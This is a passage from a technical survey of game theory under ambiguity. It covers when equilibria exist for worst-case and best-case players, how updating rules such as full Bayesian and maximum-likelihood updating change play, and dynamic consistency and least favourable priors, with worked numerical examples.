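The distribution-based proof used concavity, and *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information* (Azrieli and Teper, 2009) shows that the result needs something like it. In the paper's example, two players are equally uninformed about the state and have the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
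|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 chooses Up with probability x, and player 2 chooses Left with probability y. Player 1's expected payoff is xy in state 1 and (1 − x)(1 − y) in state 2. Player 2's is (1 − x)y in state 1 and x(1 − y) in state 2. Both players are optimists who value a choice by its expected payoff in the better of the two states.

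If y is above ½, player 1's best choice is Up, worth y. If y is below ½, it is Down, worth 1 − y. At y = ½ both are worth ½, but tossing a fair coin between them is worth only ¼, because it gives ¼ in each state and so neither state offers anything better. Player 1 therefore never randomises, and the same reasoning applies to player 2. That leaves the four pure profiles, and none is an equilibrium because in each one a player wants to switch. Player 1 answers Left with Up, player 2 answers Up with Right, player 1 answers Right with Down, and player 2 answers Down with Left.

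The proof fails because a player's best replies need not form a convex set. Against y = ½, player 1's best replies are Up and Down but no mixture of the two, so the best reply can jump from one to the other and skip the mixture at which the two players' best replies would have met.

With worst-case players in the same game, the gap closes. Player 1 now wants to even out the two states, which requires x = 1 − y, while player 2 needs y = x. These conditions meet at x = y = ½, where each player gets ¼ whatever the state. (All four pure profiles are distribution-based equilibria too, though poor ones. Against an opponent who does not randomise, a worst-case player gets zero in one of the states no matter what.)

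### Existence in every game requires ambiguity aversion

Azrieli and Teper turn the example into a general theorem. They fix a finite set of states and a set of players, and describe each player by a function J that assigns a value to every list of utilities, one for each state. J is continuous, and it rises if the utility rises in every state. They use the distribution-based kind of equilibrium. Their results are for plans made before the players learn their types. They note that analogous results hold afterwards, if the conditions apply to the players' preferences after each possible event.

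The theorem is that an equilibrium exists in every game these players could face if and only if each player's J is *quasi-concave*, meaning that a mixture of two options is worth at least as much as the less valuable one. This property formalizes ambiguity aversion. It is weaker than concavity, which requires the mixture to be worth at least the weighted average of the two options' values.

If the players are ambiguity averse, an equilibrium exists by the familiar fixed-point argument, since quasi-concavity is enough to make each player's set of best replies convex. For the converse, Azrieli and Teper take a player who is not ambiguity averse and build a game without an equilibrium. Such a player has two equally good options and some mixture of them that is worse than either. On the way from that mixture to each option, there is a first point that is as good as the options themselves. These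 two points, f and g, are equally good, and every mixture strictly between them is worse than both.

The player then plays against an opponent whose payoffs do not depend on the state. Here is one such game for an optimist with f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). Each cell shows the optimist's utilities in the two states, then the opponent's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | (0.9, 0.1); 1 | (1, 0); 0 |
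| **Down** | (0, 1); 0 | (0.1, 0.9); 1 |

The optimist prefers Down against Left, by 1 to 0.9, and Up against Right by the same margin. The opponent prefers Left against Up and Right against Down, so no pure profile is stable. The opponent would randomise only if the optimist chose Up exactly half the time. But that would put the optimist near the middle of the line between f and g, where the value is at most 0.55, so the optimist would rather play Down, which is worth at least 0.9. The general proof is the same, except that points close enough to f and g replace the two cells at 0.9 and 0.1.

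One player who is not ambiguity averse is therefore enough to cause the failure. The opponent faces no ambiguity in this game, so their attitude to ambiguity does not matter.

Azrieli and Teper call their results "not surprising from a mathematical point of view". They find the converse direction more interesting because it draws a conclusion about preferences from the existence of equilibrium. That conclusion requires an equilibrium to exist in *every* game. An equilibrium in one particular game would not be enough, since many games have equilibria whatever the players' attitudes.

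### What existence says about the worst-prior rule

Many kinds of player satisfy quasi-concavity. Azrieli and Teper narrow these down with two further properties. *Translation invariance* means that adding a constant c to the utility in every state adds c to the option's value. *Homogeneity* means that multiplying the utility in every state by a positive number multiplies the option's value by the same number.

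With translation invariance, quasi-concavity and concavity become the same thing. Suppose that f is worth d more than g. Adding d to g in every state makes the two equally good, so by quasi-concavity any mixture of f and the improved g is worth at least J(f). If λ is the weight on f, the improvement contributes exactly (1 − λ)d to the value of the mixture. Subtracting it gives

$$J(\lambda f+(1-\lambda)g)\ge J(f)-(1-\lambda)d=\lambda J(f)+(1-\lambda)J(g),$$

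which is concavity. Homogeneity has the same effect if all utilities are non-negative, but not otherwise. With two states, take a player who adds up the two utilities and doubles the total if it is positive. This rule is homogeneous and quasi-concave, so equilibria always exist, but it is not concave.

Combining these results with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms gives a new characterisation of worst-case players. If the players' values are monotonic, translation invariant and homogeneous, then an equilibrium exists in every game exactly when each player follows the worst-prior rule with some closed convex set of priors. This set is unique for each player. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses an axiom about a single person's liking for mixtures where this result uses the existence of equilibrium.

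Without homogeneity, the players have *variational preferences*, a broader class that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006. Such a player attaches a penalty c(p) to each prior, with a lowest penalty of zero, and values an option at

$$J(f)=\min_p\,\big(E_p[f]+c(p)\big).$$

A variational player assigns high penalties to priors they consider far-fetched. The worst-prior rule is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the prior set and infinite outside it. Suppose instead that the penalty is 10(p − ½)², where p is the probability of state 1. If option T pays 4 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, its value is the minimum of 4p plus the penalty, which is 1.6 at p = 0.3. Doubling the payment to 8 moves the minimum to p = 0.1 and raises the value only to 2.4, whereas a worst-case player's value would double. Variational players therefore take less likely priors seriously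 when more is at stake, and they still have an equilibrium in every game.

The theorem also covers the Choquet model, in which the weights on events make up a *capacity*. A capacity is convex if, for any two events, the sum of their weights is at most the weight of their union plus the weight of their overlap. Choquet players with convex capacities are worst-case players. For example, if two states have weight 0.3 each, the player behaves as if p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and chooses by the worst case. If the weights are 0.7 each, the capacity is not convex, and the player chooses by the best case over the same interval. If even one player has a non-convex capacity, some game has no equilibrium. The optimists in the example above have non-convex capacities because they give every non-empty event a weight of 1.

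### Players who use the best prior

In Yang's enterprising game, players choose by the best case. Yang cites experiments in which people sought ambiguity as often as they avoided it, and suggests that optimism about uncertain gains is part of why people bid in auctions or start firms.

The value of a choice is still continuous for these players, so action-based equilibria always exist. The optimists' game has one in which each player expects the other to choose each action with probability ½. Up and Down are then each worth ½, and so are Left and Right.

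With finitely many possible payoffs, every distribution-based equilibrium is also action-based, because a mixture worth no more than the weighted average of its parts can be best only if every part is also best. A distribution-based equilibrium does not always exist, though Yang leaves this unclear. Azrieli and Teper's optimists provide a counterexample, because they are enterprising players whose prior set contains every distribution over the two states.

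An equilibrium can fail to exist even when the players are much less optimistic. Suppose that both players know that p lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and use whichever value is better for them. Up is then worth 0.51y and Down 0.51(1 − y), so player 1 still switches at y = ½. At that point a mixture is still worth slightly less than either action, and the same cycle of replies follows. If p is exactly one half, both players are expected-utility maximisers and have an equilibrium at x = y = ½, but any optimism, however slight, removes it. This is consistent with Yang's Theorem 2, which concerns the limits of equilibria that exist and does not imply that an equilibrium survives a small change in attitudes.

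Pure strategies avoid the problem, because a best-prior player can always do as well with some single action as with any mixture. The two notions therefore agree on which pure profiles are equilibria, if the actions form compact sets in a finite-dimensional space. Yang shows that such equilibria exist in some games with *strategic complementarities*, where each player wants to choose a higher action if the others do, as when a firm raises its price in response to its rivals' higher prices. The players must be able to put ordinary probabilities on each other's types and face ambiguity only about other facts, such as the demand for the product. Under these conditions, there are pure equilibria in which higher types choose higher actions. The optimists' game lacks this structure, because player 1 wants to match Up with Left while player 2 wants to avoid that match.

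### Discontinuous payoffs and infinitely many types

In many economic games, a tiny change in an action has a large effect on the payoff. For example, raising a bid from one cent below a rival's to one cent above it can win the whole prize instead of nothing. The continuity assumption then fails, and so does the closed-graph property that depends on it.

For expected-utility players, economists have found conditions under which an equilibrium exists anyway. He and Yannelis (2016), in *Existence of equilibria in discontinuous Bayesian games*, give conditions that a modeller can check directly from the game's description, and apply them to an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, with general tie-breaking rules. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) drops the assumption that the players share a prior. It builds on Balder's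 1988 existence theorem for continuous payoffs and adapts conditions from Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean for discontinuous ones. The paper applies its results to a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce without full information.

These theorems cover players who each have one prior, even if the priors differ. They do not automatically extend to players with sets of priors, because which prior is worst can change with the strategies. Negative results do carry over, because an expected-utility player is a worst-case player whose set contains only one prior. *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* describes a game in which, under every strategy profile, some player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Such a game cannot be finite, so an existence theorem for games with infinitely many types needs some extra condition, whether the players are worst-case or expected-utility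 players.

Yang considers the restriction to finitely many types the most immediate one to remove. It excludes the standard auction model, in which a bidder's type can be any number in an interval. Yang expects that removing it will require a different way of describing the players' information and a careful definition of when two preferences are close if there are infinitely many types.

One way to avoid the restriction is to let players rank entire strategy profiles instead of their own payoffs. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky do this in *Savage games* and find conditions under which an equilibrium exists without anyone randomising. Yang objects that this approach requires players to be too sophisticated, because they must have preferences over everybody's complete plans, including plans they may never observe.

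More recently, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) draws on the study of financial risk. It gives each player a *coherent risk measure*, a rule that assigns a number to an uncertain loss. A coherent measure never ranks a larger loss as less risky or penalises diversification, and it satisfies translation invariance and homogeneity. These are nearly the properties in Azrieli and Teper's characterisation of worst-case players, and every such measure is the highest expected loss over some set of priors. A common example is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, which equals the highest expected loss over all priors that multiply each original probability by at most ten.

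Liu's interpretation is different, because the players all know the true prior and use the larger set only to express their dislike of risk, but the mathematics of existence is much the same. Liu shows that equilibria in randomised strategies exist for finitely many types and actions, both before and after the players learn their types. Liu also reports that coherence is enough to extend the results to continuous types and actions, where an equilibrium exists in pure strategies.

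## What happens when players receive private information?

The existence proofs start from the set of distributions a player holds after learning their type, and the proofs work for almost any such set. How the player derives that set from their priors is a separate problem. An expected-utility player applies Bayes' rule to one prior and gets one new distribution, but a worst-case player has many priors to update and may also want to drop some of them, since a signal can be evidence against a prior.

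### Two updating rules

Let t stand for the set of states in which the player would receive a particular signal. Under a prior P, Bayes' rule changes the probability of an event E to

$$P(E\mid t)=\frac{P(E\cap t)}{P(t)}.$$

*Full Bayesian updating* applies this formula to every prior in the set $\mathcal P$ and keeps all the results:

$$\Phi(t)=\{P(\cdot\mid t):P\in\mathcal P\}.$$

*Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the results from the priors that made the signal most likely:

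$$\Phi(t)=\{P(\cdot\mid t):P\in\mathcal P\ \text{ and }\ P(t)\ge P'(t)\ \text{ for all } P'\in\mathcal P\}.$$

Kajii and Ui describe two investors waiting for a firm's rating, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Both know that the chance of a good rating, 1 or 2, is exactly one half, but they know nothing else about the probabilities. One investor can recognise a very bad firm and learns that the rating will not be 4. Under a prior that gave rating 3 probability x, the chance of a good rating is then 0.5/(0.5 + x). Since x could be anything from 0 to 0.5, full Bayesian updating turns a chance of exactly 0.5 into a range from 0.5 to 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors with x = 0.5, which gave a rating of 4 zero probability, so the chance stays at 0.5.

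The full Bayesian investor has learned something true and relevant but is now less sure about the odds, because this investor cannot tell whether rating 4 was impossible or was possible and happened not to occur. The maximum-likelihood investor concludes that it was impossible.

Both rules can seem unreasonable. A player who uses full Bayesian updating takes a prior just as seriously after a signal that the prior made very unlikely. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the player drops any prior that made the signal even slightly less likely than another prior did. Kajii and Ui treat the rule as part of the description of the game, like the payoffs. They argue that several rules are reasonable and lead to different play, and that a theory would explain too much if theorists could choose the rule afterwards.

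### A signal that makes a small danger look large

In Kajii and Ui's first example, states 1 and 2 are bad, and each has probability ε/2. When ε is 0.1, each bad state has probability 0.05, states 3a and 3b have a combined probability of 0.45, and so do states 4a and 4b. The players do not know how the 0.45 is split within either pair. Player 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 3a, 3b} or {2, 4a, 4b}. Player 2 receives signal A in states 1, 3a and 4a, and signal B in states 2, 3b and 4b.

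Player 2 chooses between a risky action α, which pays 1 in a good state and −2 in a bad one, and a safe action β, which always pays 0. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing the same action as player 2, and nothing otherwise.

Without signals, everyone agrees that a bad state has probability 0.1. Player 2 then values α at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and plays it, and player 1 follows.

Now suppose that player 2 receives signal A and uses full Bayesian updating. If states 3a and 4a together have prior probability z, the probability of a bad state is

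$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+z},\qquad 0\le z\le 0.9,$$

which ranges from about 0.05 to 1. Signal B gives the same range, with 0.9 − z in place of z. After either signal, the worst prior makes a bad state certain, so α is worth −2 and player 2 plays β. Randomising does not help, since playing α with probability p is worth −2p.

Given player 1's signal, the probability of a bad state is exactly 0.1, because 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. Player 1 therefore faces no ambiguity about that event, but still has to play β to match player 2. Under both definitions of equilibrium, the only equilibrium is for both players to always choose β. Kajii and Ui point out that player 1 could just as well be an expected-utility player with any one of the priors.

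Player 2 fears z = 0 after signal A and z = 0.9 after signal B. An expected-utility player could not react to both signals this way. With z = 0, signal A would prove that the state is bad, but it would arrive only 5% of the time. Signal B would arrive the other 95% of the time and lower the probability of a bad state to about 0.05, so the average would stay at 0.1.

Maximum-likelihood updating makes the opposite error: player 2 would be more confident after either signal than before it. Player 2 would keep z = 0.9 after signal A and z = 0 after signal B, so the probability of a bad state would fall to about 0.05 in both cases, and the action α would be worth about 0.84.

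For a general ε, full Bayesian updating gives a range from ε/(2 − ε) to 1. At ε = 0.001 this is roughly 0.0005 to 1, and player 2 still plays β. At ε = 0 the bad states are impossible, so player 2 plays α and the equilibrium jumps. Yang's continuity theorem still holds because the updated range jumps too. As ε shrinks, the range approaches the whole interval from 0 to 1. At ε = 0 it is the single value 0, because the prior that produced the upper end of 1 now gives signal A zero probability and can't be updated by Bayes' rule.

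### Types that fear different priors

In Kajii and Ui's second example, the ambiguity is only about what the other player knows, not about payoffs. States 1 and 3 each have probability 0.25. States 2a and 2b have a combined probability of 0.5, split in an unknown way. Player 1 sees the state, while player 2 learns only whether it is in {1, 2a} or {2b, 3}.

Player 2 always gets 1 from β, and gets 3 from α if player 1 also plays α and 0 otherwise. So player 2 prefers α if player 1 plays it with probability greater than one-third. In states 2a and 2b, player 1 gets 1 from α and 0 from β, whatever player 2 does. In states 1 and 3, player 1 wants to match player 2, and gets 3 if both play α, 1 if both play β and 0 if they differ.

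In one profile, player 2 always plays β, while player 1 plays β in states 1 and 3 and α in states 2a and 2b. Player 1's strategy is clearly a best response. Player 2's may or may not be, depending on the updating. The numbers are the same after either signal.

| Player 2's beliefs | Chance that player 1 plays α | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
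| Maximum-likelihood updating | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| One prior, with 2a and 2b equally likely | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The profile is an equilibrium under full Bayesian updating but not under maximum-likelihood updating, where the only equilibrium is for both players always to play α.

No other single prior in the set supports the profile either. An expected-utility player 2 would play β after learning {1, 2a} only if state 2a had a prior probability of at most 0.125, and would play β after learning {2b, 3} only if the same were true of state 2b. Both conditions cannot hold, because the two probabilities add up to 0.5. The worst-case player 2 fears a different prior after each signal: one that gives state 2a zero probability after {1, 2a}, and one that gives state 2b zero probability after {2b, 3}.

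Here ambiguity adds an equilibrium that neither player would prefer to the one in which both always choose α. Always choosing α is also an equilibrium under full Bayesian updating, and it gives player 2 a payoff of three instead of one and player 1 at least as much in every state.

### Ambiguous signals in a crowd

Ambiguity can also remove good equilibria in larger groups. *Strategic ambiguity in global games* (Ui, 2025) studies *global games*, in which many players receive noisy private signals about one state and an action becomes more attractive as more of them take it.

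In an example from Ui's working paper, each player in a large crowd can invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and staying out pays 0. The project succeeds only if more than two thirds of the players invest and the state is good, which has probability one half. Each player receives a signal that matches the state with probability p, independently of the others.

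If p is known, there is always an equilibrium with investment. When p is at most two thirds, everyone can invest, because even players with bad signals do not lose on average by investing. When p is higher, players with good signals can invest without the others, because there are enough of them in the good state.

Now suppose that p could be anything from ½ to 1 and the players use full Bayesian updating. A player with a bad signal fears that p is 1, which would make the signal perfectly accurate and the state certainly bad, and stays out. A player with a good signal knows this and fears that p is ½, which would make the signal worthless. Half of the others would then have bad signals and stay out, and the project would fail. So nobody invests, and this is the only equilibrium. A range for p from 0.6 to 0.8 has the same effect.

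Ui calls the players' doubt about each other's actions, which comes only from doubt about each other's signals, *strategic ambiguity*.

Ui also analyses a model in which investing yields a payoff of θ + l − 1, where θ is the normally distributed state and l is the share of players who invest. Each player's signal equals θ plus normally distributed noise, and players invest if their signal is above a cutoff. When the precision of the noise (one divided by its variance) is known, a player whose signal is at the equilibrium cutoff must be indifferent between investing and not investing. When the precision is ambiguous, the highest equilibrium cutoff is the highest that any precision in the range would give if it were known. Ambiguity therefore makes more players choose the *safe action*, not investing, which has a constant payoff.

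When players know how precise their signals are, more noise can lower the cutoff for investing. For example, if θ has mean 0.55 and precision 2, and signals also have precision 2, the cutoff is about 0.36. If the signals' precision falls to 1, players rely more on the mean, which favours investing if half of the others invest, and the cutoff drops to about 0.08. But if the signals' precision could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the cutoff rises to about 0.44, because a player who sees a signal below the mean, such as 0.4, fears that it is precise.

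How news of more ambiguous quality affects the likelihood of a financial crisis depends on which action is safe. For speculators deciding whether to attack a currency, the safe action is not to attack, so Ui finds that such news makes a currency crisis less likely. For creditors deciding whether to renew a loan, the safe action is to refuse, so such news makes a debt crisis more likely. Ui contrasts this with Iachan and Nenov's result that merely noisier news makes a currency crisis more likely and, in a standard model, does not affect the likelihood of a debt crisis.

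### When the best plan stops being best

In the first example with ε = 0.1, suppose that player 2 can commit to a plan before any signal arrives. Always playing α is worth 0.7 under every prior in the set, and always playing β is worth 0, so player 2 would choose α in advance. But after either signal, player 2 would rather play β. This reversal makes player 2 *dynamically inconsistent*.

This cannot happen to an expected-utility player who expects every signal with positive probability. The value of that player's plan is an average of its values after the different signals, so the best plan is the one that does best after each of them. A worst-case player takes a minimum as well, and it matters when. With u for the payoff from the plan,

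$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_t P(t)\,E_P[u\mid t]\ \ \ge\ \ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_t P(t)\min_{Q\in\mathcal P}E_Q[u\mid t].$$

The left side uses the single prior that is worst for the plan as a whole, while the right side uses the worst prior for each signal separately. For the plan of always playing α, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is −2. Any prior that makes α look worse after signal A makes it look better after signal B, so the plan is a hedge. Once a signal has arrived, player 2 considers only how α does after that signal and no longer counts the offsetting payoff after the other one.

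In an *ex ante equilibrium*, each player's whole plan is best before the signals arrive, given the others' plans. In an *interim equilibrium*, the kind used so far in this section, each type's action is best after its signal. The two coincide in Harsanyi's games if every type has a positive probability. In the first example, the players always choose α in the ex ante equilibrium and always choose β in the interim one.

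Kajii and Ui consider the interim notion more relevant in practice, since people usually act after they learn their own type. The ex ante notion suits a player who can commit, such as a firm that gives its bidding agent binding instructions. Many economic situations involve decisions at both stages. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, notes that people may sign a contract before they learn their type and want to renegotiate it afterwards.

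Dynamic inconsistency also makes information harmful. Player 2 gets a payoff of 0.7 without a signal and 0 with one, so they would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid the signal. An expected-utility player facing the same decision would never give up any payoff to avoid free information, because they could ignore it.

### Prior sets that keep players consistent

One remedy is to restrict the prior set. Take the probabilities of the signals from one prior in the set, and for each signal take the updated distribution from any prior in the set, perhaps a different one each time. These combine into the distribution

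$$P'(\omega)=P(t)\,Q_t(\omega\mid t)\qquad\text{for each state }\omega\text{ in }t.$$

A prior set is *rectangular* if it contains every distribution that can be built in this way. The two sides of the inequality are then always equal, because the set includes the prior that combines the worst-case beliefs after each signal. As Ellis summarizes the result, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a worst-case player who ignores states that have been ruled out can be consistent only if the set is rectangular for that player's signals.

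Pahlke (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, illustrates the idea with a game from Aryal and Stauber. The state is L, R or O. State R has a probability of at least 0.9 (one choice of a parameter in the game), and the rest can be split between L and O in any way. A player learns whether the state is O. If it is, the player has no choice and gets −1. Otherwise, the player chooses M or N. M gives a payoff of 0 in state L and 101 in state R, while N gives 101 in L and 100 in R.

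| Action | Worst case in advance | Worst case after "not O" | Worst case in advance, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90.8 | 90.9 | 81.7 |
| N | 89.9 | 100 | 89.9 |

In advance, the player's worst prior puts the spare probability of 0.1 on O, where the choice makes no difference, and M looks slightly better. After O is ruled out, the player worries about L instead and prefers N. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one has a further prior with probability 0.1 on O, 0.09 on L and 0.81 on R. This prior combines both worries, so N now looks better in advance too. (If the player can randomise, the best choice is to play M about one time in a hundred, and the rectangular set makes this the best plan as well.)

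The drawback is that the new prior gives R a probability of only 0.81, although the player knew that it was at least 0.9. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* shows more generally that consistent players may have to hold priors that the available information excludes.

The first Kajii–Ui example is an extreme case. After each signal, some prior makes a bad state certain, so a rectangular set must contain a prior that makes a bad state certain from the start. Player 2 would have to allow that a probability known to be 0.1 might be 1. Player 2 is then consistent, but only because α now looks as bad before the signal as after it, and the 0.7 is still lost.

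Ellis proves that the restrictions are even stronger when all players share one prior set. Ellis assumes that every combination of types is possible, that players are dynamically consistent, and that they ignore what would have happened after other signals, a property called *consequentialism*. Then there can be no ambiguity about the players' types. The prior set must be rectangular for every player's signals at once, so it can allow only one distribution over types. The players can still face ambiguity about other facts, such as how much oil a field holds given what each company has learned.

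Pahlke avoids this result by giving the players different prior sets. They start with the same imprecise information, but each expects to learn different things, so each needs a different rectangular set. In a game with several stages, what a player learns also depends on the opponents' moves, so the sets depend on the opponents' strategies. Pahlke shows that games of this kind have a *sequential equilibrium*, in which every strategy is also best at points that the players do not expect to reach, and beliefs at those points are limits of the beliefs that would follow from small mistakes. The revised journal version, Pahlke (2022), uses the same belief-formation approach.

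The method has limits. *A note on Kuhn's Theorem* (2014) gives a game in which rectangularity cannot restore consistency, even though no player forgets anything. Pahlke's construction also produces a different prior set for each strategy profile, so testing each profile can mean analysing a different game. The prior that is worst in advance also updates to the one that is worst later, so one could replace each player's set with that single prior. Pahlke replies that this would leave the choice of prior unexplained.

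### Updating that protects the plan

The other remedy is to keep the prior beliefs and change the updating rule. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, do this for players with *smooth ambiguity preferences*. Such a player gives each possible distribution π a weight μ(π), and values a strategy at

$$\sum_\pi \mu(\pi)\,\varphi\big(E_\pi[u]\big),$$

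where φ is an increasing, concave function. If φ is a straight line, the player maximises expected utility. The more it bends, the more the player cares about the distributions under which the strategy does badly, and in the limit only the worst one counts. Unlike the worst-prior rule, the model separates what players believe, μ, from how much they dislike ambiguity, φ.

A profile is *sequentially optimal* if each player's strategy is best in advance and also best at every later point, given some beliefs at that point. Hanany and colleagues prove that one can find all such profiles by assuming a particular updating rule. When a player first learns their type t, the new weight on a distribution is proportional to

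$$\mu(\pi)\,\pi(t)\times\frac{\varphi'(\text{expected payoff under }\pi\text{ in advance})}{\varphi'(\text{expected payoff under }\pi\text{ given }t)}.$$

Without the fraction, this is Bayes' rule. The fraction preserves the concerns the player had when planning. Adding a condition on beliefs at unexpected points gives a *sequential equilibrium with ambiguity*, which exists in every finite game the paper covers.

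This approach gives up consequentialism, because the new weights depend on payoffs in states that the signal has ruled out. Critics object that ambiguity should depend only on information. There is also some evidence that people do not update this way. Ellis reports that in an Ellsberg-style experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, more subjects satisfied consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

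Hanany and Klibanoff had already proposed a similar remedy for worst-case players in 2007. The player updates only some of the priors, chosen so that the original plan remains best. In the first Kajii–Ui example, player 2 would then carry out the plan to play α and keep the 0.7. A rectangular prior set also makes player 2 consistent, but it does so by changing the plan to β.

### Peace through ambiguity

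Hanany and colleagues use a game in which two small countries negotiate and a large country wants them to make peace. If both cooperate, the large country favours one of them, which gets 5 while the other gets 4. If either defects, the talks fail. The large country sees the failure but not who caused it. It can then punish one small country, which gets 0 while the other gets 10, or stay neutral, which gives each small country 6.

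Peace is impossible if the small countries share the same beliefs and maximise expected utility. Failed talks give them a total of at least 10 and peace gives them 9, so at least one of them must expect to gain by defecting.

Now suppose the large country bases its decision on a secret event that has no effect on payoffs and whose probability is ambiguous. If the event occurs, the large country punishes country 1 after a failure and favours country 2 after a peace. If not, it does the reverse. The small countries give equal weight to the event being certain and to its being impossible. Country 1 gets 4 or 5 from cooperating, and 0 or 10 from defecting. An expected-utility player would defect, since defecting yields 5 on average and cooperating yields 4.5. A worst-case player would cooperate, since the lowest payoff is 4 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Country 2 has the same payoffs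 with the event reversed. With φ(x) = −e^(−ax), both cooperate if a is at least ln(5/4), or about 0.22.

The large country must also be willing to carry out its threat. It gets 1 for punishing the country that defected, 0 for punishing the other and x for staying neutral. If x is above 1, neutrality is always better and peace is not sequentially optimal. If x is at most 1, peace is sequentially optimal when the small countries are averse enough to ambiguity. The full equilibrium requires x to be at most 0.5. The secret event gives no information about who defected, so the large country must hold the same belief about the culprit whether or not the event has occurred. It is willing to punish country 1 in one case and country 2 in the other only if it thinks each is equally likely to be guilty, which makes the expected payoff from either punishment 0.5.

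Beauchêne, Li and Li showed that a sender can also gain by using deliberately ambiguous messages to persuade a receiver. But Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, points out that the receiver's strategy in their equilibrium is generally not optimal in advance, so the sender may gain only because the receiver is inconsistent. Hanany and colleagues give an example in which an employer gains from sending ambiguous messages to two workers even though everyone's strategy is sequentially optimal. The ambiguity makes the workers weigh the possibilities differently, so the same message can persuade both to work for the employer.

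Pahlke has a simpler peace game for worst-case players, in which nature decides which country would suffer if the talks failed. Each country gets 4 from peace. A country that breaks off the talks gets 0 if it is the one punished and 9 if it is not. Let μ be the probability that nature punishes country A. Country A prefers peace if μ is above 5/9, and country B prefers it if μ is below 4/9, so no shared prior makes both prefer peace. If μ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case is 0.6 for country A and 0.4 for country B. Each then values breaking off the talks at 3.6, so both choose peace. Two expected-utility countries would both choose peace only if they had different priors, each thinking itself the more likely target.

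## Could expected-utility players with suitable priors play the same way?

The two countries in Pahlke's peace game behave as expected-utility countries would if each thought itself the more likely target. More generally, if worst-case players choose whole plans in advance and may randomise, expected-utility players with the right priors could play the same equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines and identifies the priors.

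### The least favourable prior

Take an ex ante distribution-based equilibrium, in which each player's randomised plan has the highest worst-case payoff given the others' plans. Hold the others' plans fixed and consider one player. If this player follows plan $s$ and the state is $\omega$, the expected payoff is some number $h(s,\omega)$, so under a prior $P$ the plan is worth

$$U(s,P)=\sum_\omega P(\omega)\,h(s,\omega).$$

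This is linear in $P$. It is also linear in $s$, because the player has only one type in each state, and $h$ averages the payoffs using the probabilities with which that type picks each action. Suppose that the prior set $\mathcal P$ is convex as well as closed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

$$\max_s\min_{P\in\mathcal P}U(s,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_s U(s,P)=v.$$

On the left, the player commits to a plan and then faces the worst prior for it. On the right, the player knows the prior before choosing. A prior $P^*$ that attains the minimum on the right is a *least favourable prior*: it is the one under which even the best plan does poorly. If $s^*$ is the player's equilibrium plan, then

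$$v=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}U(s^*,P)\le U(s^*,P^*)\le\max_s U(s,P^*)=v.$$

Both ends equal $v$, so the terms in between do too, and $s^*$ is a best plan for an expected-utility player with prior $P^*$. The argument works for each player and changes nobody's plan, so the profile is also an equilibrium among expected-utility players, each with their own least favourable prior. Every prior in the set gives every signal positive probability, so these players would still want to follow their plans after learning their types.

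In the choice between T and B, with p between 0.3 and 0.7, the better option is worth the larger of 4p and 3 − 2p. This value is lowest at p = 0.5, where both options are worth 2, the same amount the one-third mixture guarantees. An expected-utility player with a prior of 0.5 is indifferent between T, B and every mixture of them, while the worst-case player strictly prefers the one-third mixture. So an expected-utility player with a suitable prior may make the same choice as the worst-case player, but the prior isn't enough to predict that they will.

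The prior set has to be convex because the least favourable prior may be an average of its members. If the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the least favourable prior may be 0.5, which is not in the set.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) proves a version that does not depend on the worst-prior rule. If no alternative, randomised or not, is better than a given choice under every prior in a closed set, then that choice is optimal under some prior in the set's closed convex hull. This covers every ambiguity-averse player who can randomise and never passes up an option that all their priors favour. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem of 1947. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) concludes from that theorem that a person who follows Wald's approach to statistical decisions, even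 his minmax rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility.

### Whose prior, and for which game?

The least favourable priors usually differ between players. In the peace game, the least favourable probabilities that country A is the target range from 5/9 to 0.6 for A and from 0.4 to 4/9 for B. These ranges do not overlap, even though both countries have the same set of priors. An observer who assumed they were expected-utility players would conclude that they disagreed about how likely A is to be the target.

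Most applied game theory follows Harsanyi in assuming a common prior, and the equivalence fails under that assumption. Hanany and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of equilibria that players with shared beliefs can reach. In an online appendix, they give a three-player game with a course of play that can occur when two of the players are sufficiently ambiguity averse, but that occurs in no ex ante equilibrium if those two maximise expected utility.

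The least favourable prior also depends on the payoffs and on what the opponents do. T's payoff of 4 in state 1 could be an average against a low-cost rival that expands half the time, with T earning 2 when the rival expands and 6 when it doesn't. If the rival stops expanding, T's payoff in state 1 rises to 6. T and B are then equally good when 6p = 3 − 2p, so the least favourable prior falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The worst-case player now chooses T with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 2.25 in both states.

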